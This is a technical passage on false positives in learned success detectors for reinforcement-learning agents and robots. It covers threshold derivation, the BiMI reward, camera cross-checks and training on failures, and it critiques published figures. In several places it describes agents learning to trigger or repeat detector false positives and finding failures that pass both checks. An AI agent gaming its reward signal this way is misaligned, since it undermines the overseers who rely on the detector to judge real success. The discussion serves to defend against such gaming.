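Huang and colleagues describe two faults in similarity scores. The first, state entanglement, is that a score reflects similar wording more than similar outcomes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share three of their four words, so their embeddings may be close even though the agent ends up with a different pill. The second, composition insensitivity, is that the score drops too little when the agent skips a step or does the steps out of order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can score high just for picking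 up the tool.

Huang and colleagues tested for these faults by taking recorded trajectories with matching instructions and altering either the trajectory or the instruction. They played the frames backwards, added "do not" to the instruction, joined two examples and swapped the order of either the trajectories or the instructions, or cut half of a joined example. The altered pairs still scored highly. Cutting half of a joined instruction is a doubtful test, because an agent that carries out two instructions has also carried out the first. The other alterations mostly turn a success into a failure.

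More training can't fully fix composition insensitivity in a single-frame detector like Pixl2R, because the frame contains no information about the order of earlier steps unless they leave a visible trace.

Newer detectors address both faults more directly. Liang and colleagues trained ROBOMETER on videos paired with the instruction for a different task, with the target progress set to zero. They also played parts of successful videos backwards and lowered the target progress to match. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model with no extra training. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, and the reward is the log-probability that the model's next word is "True". The reward averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, about a 29-fold difference in probability.

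Those instructions described other tasks, so the test doesn't show how the model handles near misses. In the drawer experiments, ROBOMETER had trouble with one kind of near miss, the right action on the wrong drawer.

### Accuracy on recorded attempts

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors for Crafter on labelled examples from expert play. Agents trained with Pixl2R did badly despite its reported precision and recall of about 98% on test data.

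However, the reported precision of 98% can't be right if the other reported scores are. If precision and recall were both 98%, at least 96% of all verdicts would be correct, whatever the share of successes, but the reported accuracy is 90.3%. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), would be 0.98, but the reported value is 0.76.

Huang and colleagues list accuracy, F1 score and recall for nine combinations of game and detector, and these scores consistently imply that about 15% of the test pairs were successes. Pixl2R's precision in Crafter would then be about 62%, and it would have accepted about 11% of failures as successes. If only 1% of the situations an agent encounters were successes, 8% of this detector's signals would be correct. These numbers make the agents' weak performance much less surprising, even without the effect of unfamiliar scenes during training.

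Chen and colleagues tested success detection on 279 recorded attempts by a robot arm, 150 of them successful. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It was 96.5% for TOPReward with a 32-billion-parameter model, 93.9% for TOPReward with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 93.0% for ROBOMETER.

A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still produce many false positives. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 96.5% that misses 10% of successes also accepts 10% of failures. At the same recall, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 93.0% accepts 21% of failures.

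An engineer also can't always tell from an F1 score which error a detector makes. Liang and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 real attempts, 70 of which failed, and reported average F1 scores of 0.81 for ROBOMETER and 0.74 for RoboReward-4B. VLAC flagged most attempts as failures and scored 0.16. If F1 measured how well the models found failures, flagging every attempt as a failure would have scored about 0.82. The scores must therefore measure something else, and an engineer can't use them to work out how many failures each detector would reward.

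Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three robot reward models with human evaluators. When a person preferred one of two attempts, guessing would match that preference 50% of the time. The models matched it 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically reward bad behaviour too much. The rankings alone can't establish this, because a model can also get a pair in the wrong order by scoring the better attempt too low. Their examples are more direct evidence. In one, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, and all three models gave increasing rewards even as the lid knocked into the bowl.

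### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the detector gives each attempt a score x. Let C_FP be the cost of rewarding a failure and C_FN the cost of missing a success. Given the score, signalling success has an average cost of C_FP · P(failure | x), and staying silent has an average cost of C_FN · P(success | x). The detector should therefore signal when

C_FN · P(success | x) > C_FP · P(failure | x)

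Bayes' rule gives the odds of success:

P(success | x) / P(failure | x) = L(x) · b / (1 − b)

Here b is the base rate and L(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a success is than a failure to produce this score. Combining the two formulas gives the rule:

signal success when L(x) > (C_FP / C_FN) · (1 − b) / b

For example, suppose 1% of attempts succeed and a false positive does five times as much harm as a miss. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 5 × 99, or 495. Even if both errors do equal harm, it has to exceed 99.

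The table applies the rule to a detector with an ROC-AUC of 96.5%, again assuming bell curves of equal width and a false positive that costs five times as much as a miss:

| Attempts that succeed | Required likelihood ratio | Failures rewarded | Successes recognised | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 0.01% | 13% | 92% |
| 50% | 5 | 2.8% | 74% | 96% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 15% | 93% | 98% |

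The best threshold for a beginner would miss 87% of a skilled agent's successes. Using the skilled agent's best threshold would be just as bad for the beginner, because only 6% of the success signals would be real.

### Adjusting the threshold during training

The base rate usually rises as the agent improves, which lowers the required likelihood ratio. An engineer can estimate it from the share of attempts that the detector accepts:

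b = (share accepted − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

If the detector accepts 12% of attempts, rewards 5% of failures and misses 10% of successes, about 8% of attempts are real successes. This estimate is wrong if the agent has learned to trigger false positives, because the old error rates no longer apply. A person therefore needs to check a sample of attempts now and then.

The harm each error does also changes, and it is harder to estimate. An untrained agent has few successes to learn from, so each miss may be very harmful. If a miss did ten times as much harm as a false positive at a base rate of 1%, the required likelihood ratio would fall from 495 to 9.9. The detector in the table would then recognise 65% of successes instead of 13%, but only 31% of its signals would be correct. An exploration bonus that keeps the agent searching reduces the harm from a miss. A false positive does more harm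 if the agent can repeat it or if it moves the instruction pointer past an unfinished step.

The rule can be applied to ROBOMETER's success output, which Liang and colleagues trained with equal total weight on successes and failures. If the output p is well calibrated under that weighting, the likelihood ratio is p / (1 − p), so their threshold of 0.6 requires a ratio of 1.5. If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, this is the right threshold when 40% of attempts succeed. On the bowl task, their robot arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85%, for which the rule gives thresholds of 0.8 and 0.15. The fixed threshold was therefore too lenient at first and too strict later. The arm learned well anyway, perhaps because most scores were far from the threshold.

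More seriously, the rule treats each verdict as a separate event. If the detector consistently accepts a particular failure, rewarding that failure makes it more common, so the harm includes every later repetition. As the agent's failures change, the likelihood ratio changes too. In the drawer experiments, the detector accepted wrong-drawer failures more often than successes at the recommended threshold. Raising the threshold would have helped little because the scores of the two groups overlapped almost completely.

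### Calibrating on successes or on failures

BiMI (binary mutual information), the reward that Huang and colleagues combined with DEIR, allows some extra misses in exchange for fewer false positives. It replaces graded similarity scores with a yes-or-no result. Huang and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a method that uses recorded examples to find a cut-off that a chosen share of new examples should pass. They use only examples of success and aim to recognise at least 90% of successes.

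The algorithm printed in the paper's appendix sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the successes' similarity scores, so only about ten of 100 recorded successes would reach it. According to the text, at least 90% should pass, and the reported recall is between 95% and 98%, so the detectors probably used a low percentile. The mistake is easy to make because conformal methods often score examples by how badly they fit, and for such scores the 90th percentile is the correct upper limit. A similarity score is higher when the fit is better, so the threshold should be near the 10th percentile, which is the tenth-lowest score when there are 100 recorded successes.

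Anyone who implements BiMI can check for this error by measuring recall on successes not used to set the threshold. A recall near 10% means the percentile is the wrong way round.

Even the corrected algorithm controls only misses. It uses no failure data, so the false positive rate can be anything from zero to 100%, depending on how failures score. In reply to the suggestion that better uncertainty estimates could replace failure data, Tian and colleagues argue that it is very difficult to calibrate a false positive rate using only successes.

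An engineer who is more worried about false positives can apply the same method to failures. With 1,000 recorded failures, accepting only scores above the tenth-highest keeps the expected false positive rate just below 1%. The engineer can then measure how many successes the detector misses at this threshold and decide whether that is acceptable.

Both guarantees require that new examples come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Training breaks this condition for failures, because it changes which failures the agent produces.

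### How BiMI pays the agent

BiMI rewards the agent once per instruction, when the score first reaches the threshold, and then moves the pointer to the next instruction. This removes the incentive to collect small rewards by standing still, as in the corridor example.

One drawback is that a single false positive now advances the pointer. The earlier rule required the scores to add up to 2.0, which took at least two steps. BiMI will therefore skip fewer instructions only if its threshold is high enough to reject most near misses.

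The other part of BiMI reduces the reward for instructions that the detector recognises too often:

reward = max( B − p(l), 0 )

B is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. To calculate p(l), Huang and colleagues measure how often each instruction l reached the threshold under the previous version of the policy, and divide by the total for all instructions. If three instructions reached the threshold on 30%, 10% and 10% of steps, their values of p(l) are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the rewards for reaching it are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8.

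This correction detects only differences in rates between instructions. If all three rates doubled because the detector had become less accurate, the rewards would stay the same. With the 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge, equal rates would reduce each reward by only about 0.01. The correction also treats an instruction that often reaches the threshold because of false positives the same as one that does so because the agent keeps succeeding.

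### Results with BiMI

Huang and colleagues tested the yes-or-no reward alone, the complete BiMI reward, and BiMI with the exploration bonus DEIR:

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEIR without a detector | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, yes-or-no reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
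| ELLM-, yes-or-no reward | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The yes-or-no reward helped most in Minigrid, where it raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI almost stopped rewarding agents for falling off cliffs and concentrated the rewards at important locations. These results support reducing false positives, but they don't isolate its effect, because BiMI also changed the size of the rewards, stopped the agent from collecting them repeatedly, and changed how the pointer moved.

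In Minigrid, adding a detector with BiMI to DEIR improved little on DEIR alone. DEIR scored 55.5 without any detector and 57.7 with Pixl2R and BiMI, a gain of 2.2 points. The gain with ELLM- was 0.7 points, far smaller than the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues describe the combination of BiMI and DEIR as a large improvement, but they compare it with the original detectors. Their reported gain of 364% for Pixl2R is measured from the original detector's score of 12.4.

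A detector clearly improved on exploration alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, where it raised the score by 53% to 60%. Huang and colleagues suggest that BiMI's occasional rewards gave the agent fixed points to aim for, while DEIR encouraged it to explore between them.

In Crafter, both combinations scored far below DEIR alone and even below plain PPO, which scored 16.8. Part of the reason is that BiMI reduces the reward for instructions that are detected often. The player has to drink water repeatedly to survive, so BiMI reduces the reward for drinking even though the detector recognises it correctly. The yes-or-no reward alone had slightly improved both detectors, but adding the reduction brought them below their original scores. An engineer could avoid this problem by reducing the reward only when many signals in a checked sample are false. The reduction can't be the whole explanation,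 because even the yes-or-no reward alone scored well below plain PPO. The fixed order of instructions in Crafter may also have lowered the agents' scores.

### Checking successes with another sensor

Engineers can also reduce false positives by adding a separate check for every verdict of success. The remedy for mathematics checkers did the reverse, using a second model to recheck rejected answers. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) tested the idea on two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket.

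Bedi varied the friction and the objects' positions so that the robot sometimes failed, and flagged successes with a simple check of the robot's joint data. For each task, he kept 500 flagged attempts and looked up the true outcomes in the simulator. The robot had failed in 47.6% of the flagged cube transfers and 31.8% of the flagged insertions. These rates are high because Bedi caused failures on purpose and used a loose check, so they don't predict how often real robots mislabel failures.

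He then trained two classifiers to find the false successes. One used the speeds of the robot's joints, and the other used the object's position and visible area in the final camera image:

| Task | Classifier input | False successes caught | True successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint speeds | 97% | 98% |
| Cube transfer | Camera image | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint speeds | 65% | 81% |
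| Peg insertion | Camera image | 94% | 99% |

For peg insertion, adding the camera check would raise precision from 68% to about 97% while rejecting only 1% of true successes. The joint-speed results are probably too optimistic. The speeds differed by as little as one part in 1,000, and Bedi warns that noise in real sensors would hide such small differences. He also used only one random seed and a scripted controller.

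A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Running the same model on the same images again would repeat most of its systematic errors, but a camera can show that a peg is out of place when the joint data look normal. The camera check in Bedi's test was easy to build because the objects had known colours. A similar check in a cluttered kitchen would need a learned detector, and an agent trained against both checks could still find failures that pass both.

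### Training on failures

Robot datasets contain few failures because researchers have mostly used them to teach robots by imitation. Collecting failures also takes time and supervision, and the robot can damage things. Tian and colleagues argue that this shortage of failures is the main reason reward models give too much reward.

Researchers tested whether a few examples of failure would help GPT-5 judge robot videos. Adding written descriptions of common failures to the prompt made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved GPT-5's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10% when the examples also included a reward for every moment of the failed attempt. To get these rewards, the researchers sampled ten sets from the model and kept one that ranked the attempts as the human evaluator had.

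Liang and colleagues trained three versions of ROBOMETER to measure the effect of training on failures at a larger scale. The first learned only to estimate progress from successful videos, the second also learned to compare pairs of videos, and the third's comparisons also included failed attempts. On new robots and scenes, the average gap between the final rewards for success and failure was 0.08 for the first version, 0.24 for the second and 0.32 for the third. In simulation, agents also learned to close a drawer and a microwave faster with the version trained on failures.

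Tian and colleagues doubt that artificial failures, made by altering successful videos, can replace real ones. In Liang and colleagues' tests, though, removing the artificial failures (reversed videos) cut the gap from 0.32 to 0.15, while removing the real unsuccessful attempts cut it only to 0.235. Artificial failures are therefore worth including, at least as a supplement to real ones. However, these gaps are averages over many kinds of failure, so a detector with a large average gap can still accept the one failure that an agent learns to repeat.

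The most relevant failures are those of the agent that the detector will train. Du and colleagues observed that new tasks and scenes usually need new labels, which suggests that general training won't cover all of them. Liang and colleagues found that fine-tuning ROBOMETER on about 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections raised the gap on that dataset from 0.14 to 0.30. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning with new failures from an agent as it learned.

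An engineer could do this in rounds. After some training, a person labels some of the attempts the detector accepted. This finds false positives much faster than labelling attempts at random. In the earlier example, with one success per 1,000 attempts and a false positive rate of 1%, 100 accepted attempts would contain about 92 false positives, while 100 random attempts would contain about one. The person should also label some high-scoring rejected attempts, because the accepted ones contain no false negatives.

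The engineer then retrains the detector on most of these labels and uses the rest to reset the threshold. Accepted attempts are a biased sample, so the engineer still needs random attempts to estimate the error rates, and many of them to confirm a low false positive rate. If the detector accepts none of 300 random failures, its false positive rate could still be about 1%. Confirming the 0.01% in the first row of the threshold table would take about 30,000 failures.

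Labels from another model are cheaper but can add errors. One of Liang and colleagues' datasets came from robots that practised without supervision, while a vision-language model chose the tasks and labelled the outcomes. Many of the labels were wrong and some of the tasks were impossible, so a second model filtered the data and removed 45% of the attempts. Treating every attempt as a failure avoids labelling but is also unsafe, because the detector learns to reject the agent's successes as the agent improves.

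Each round changes what the agent can gain from the detector's old mistakes, so the agent may find new ones. The engineer therefore has to keep sampling accepted attempts throughout training, especially when the success rate measured by the detector rises faster than the success rate in the labelled sample.
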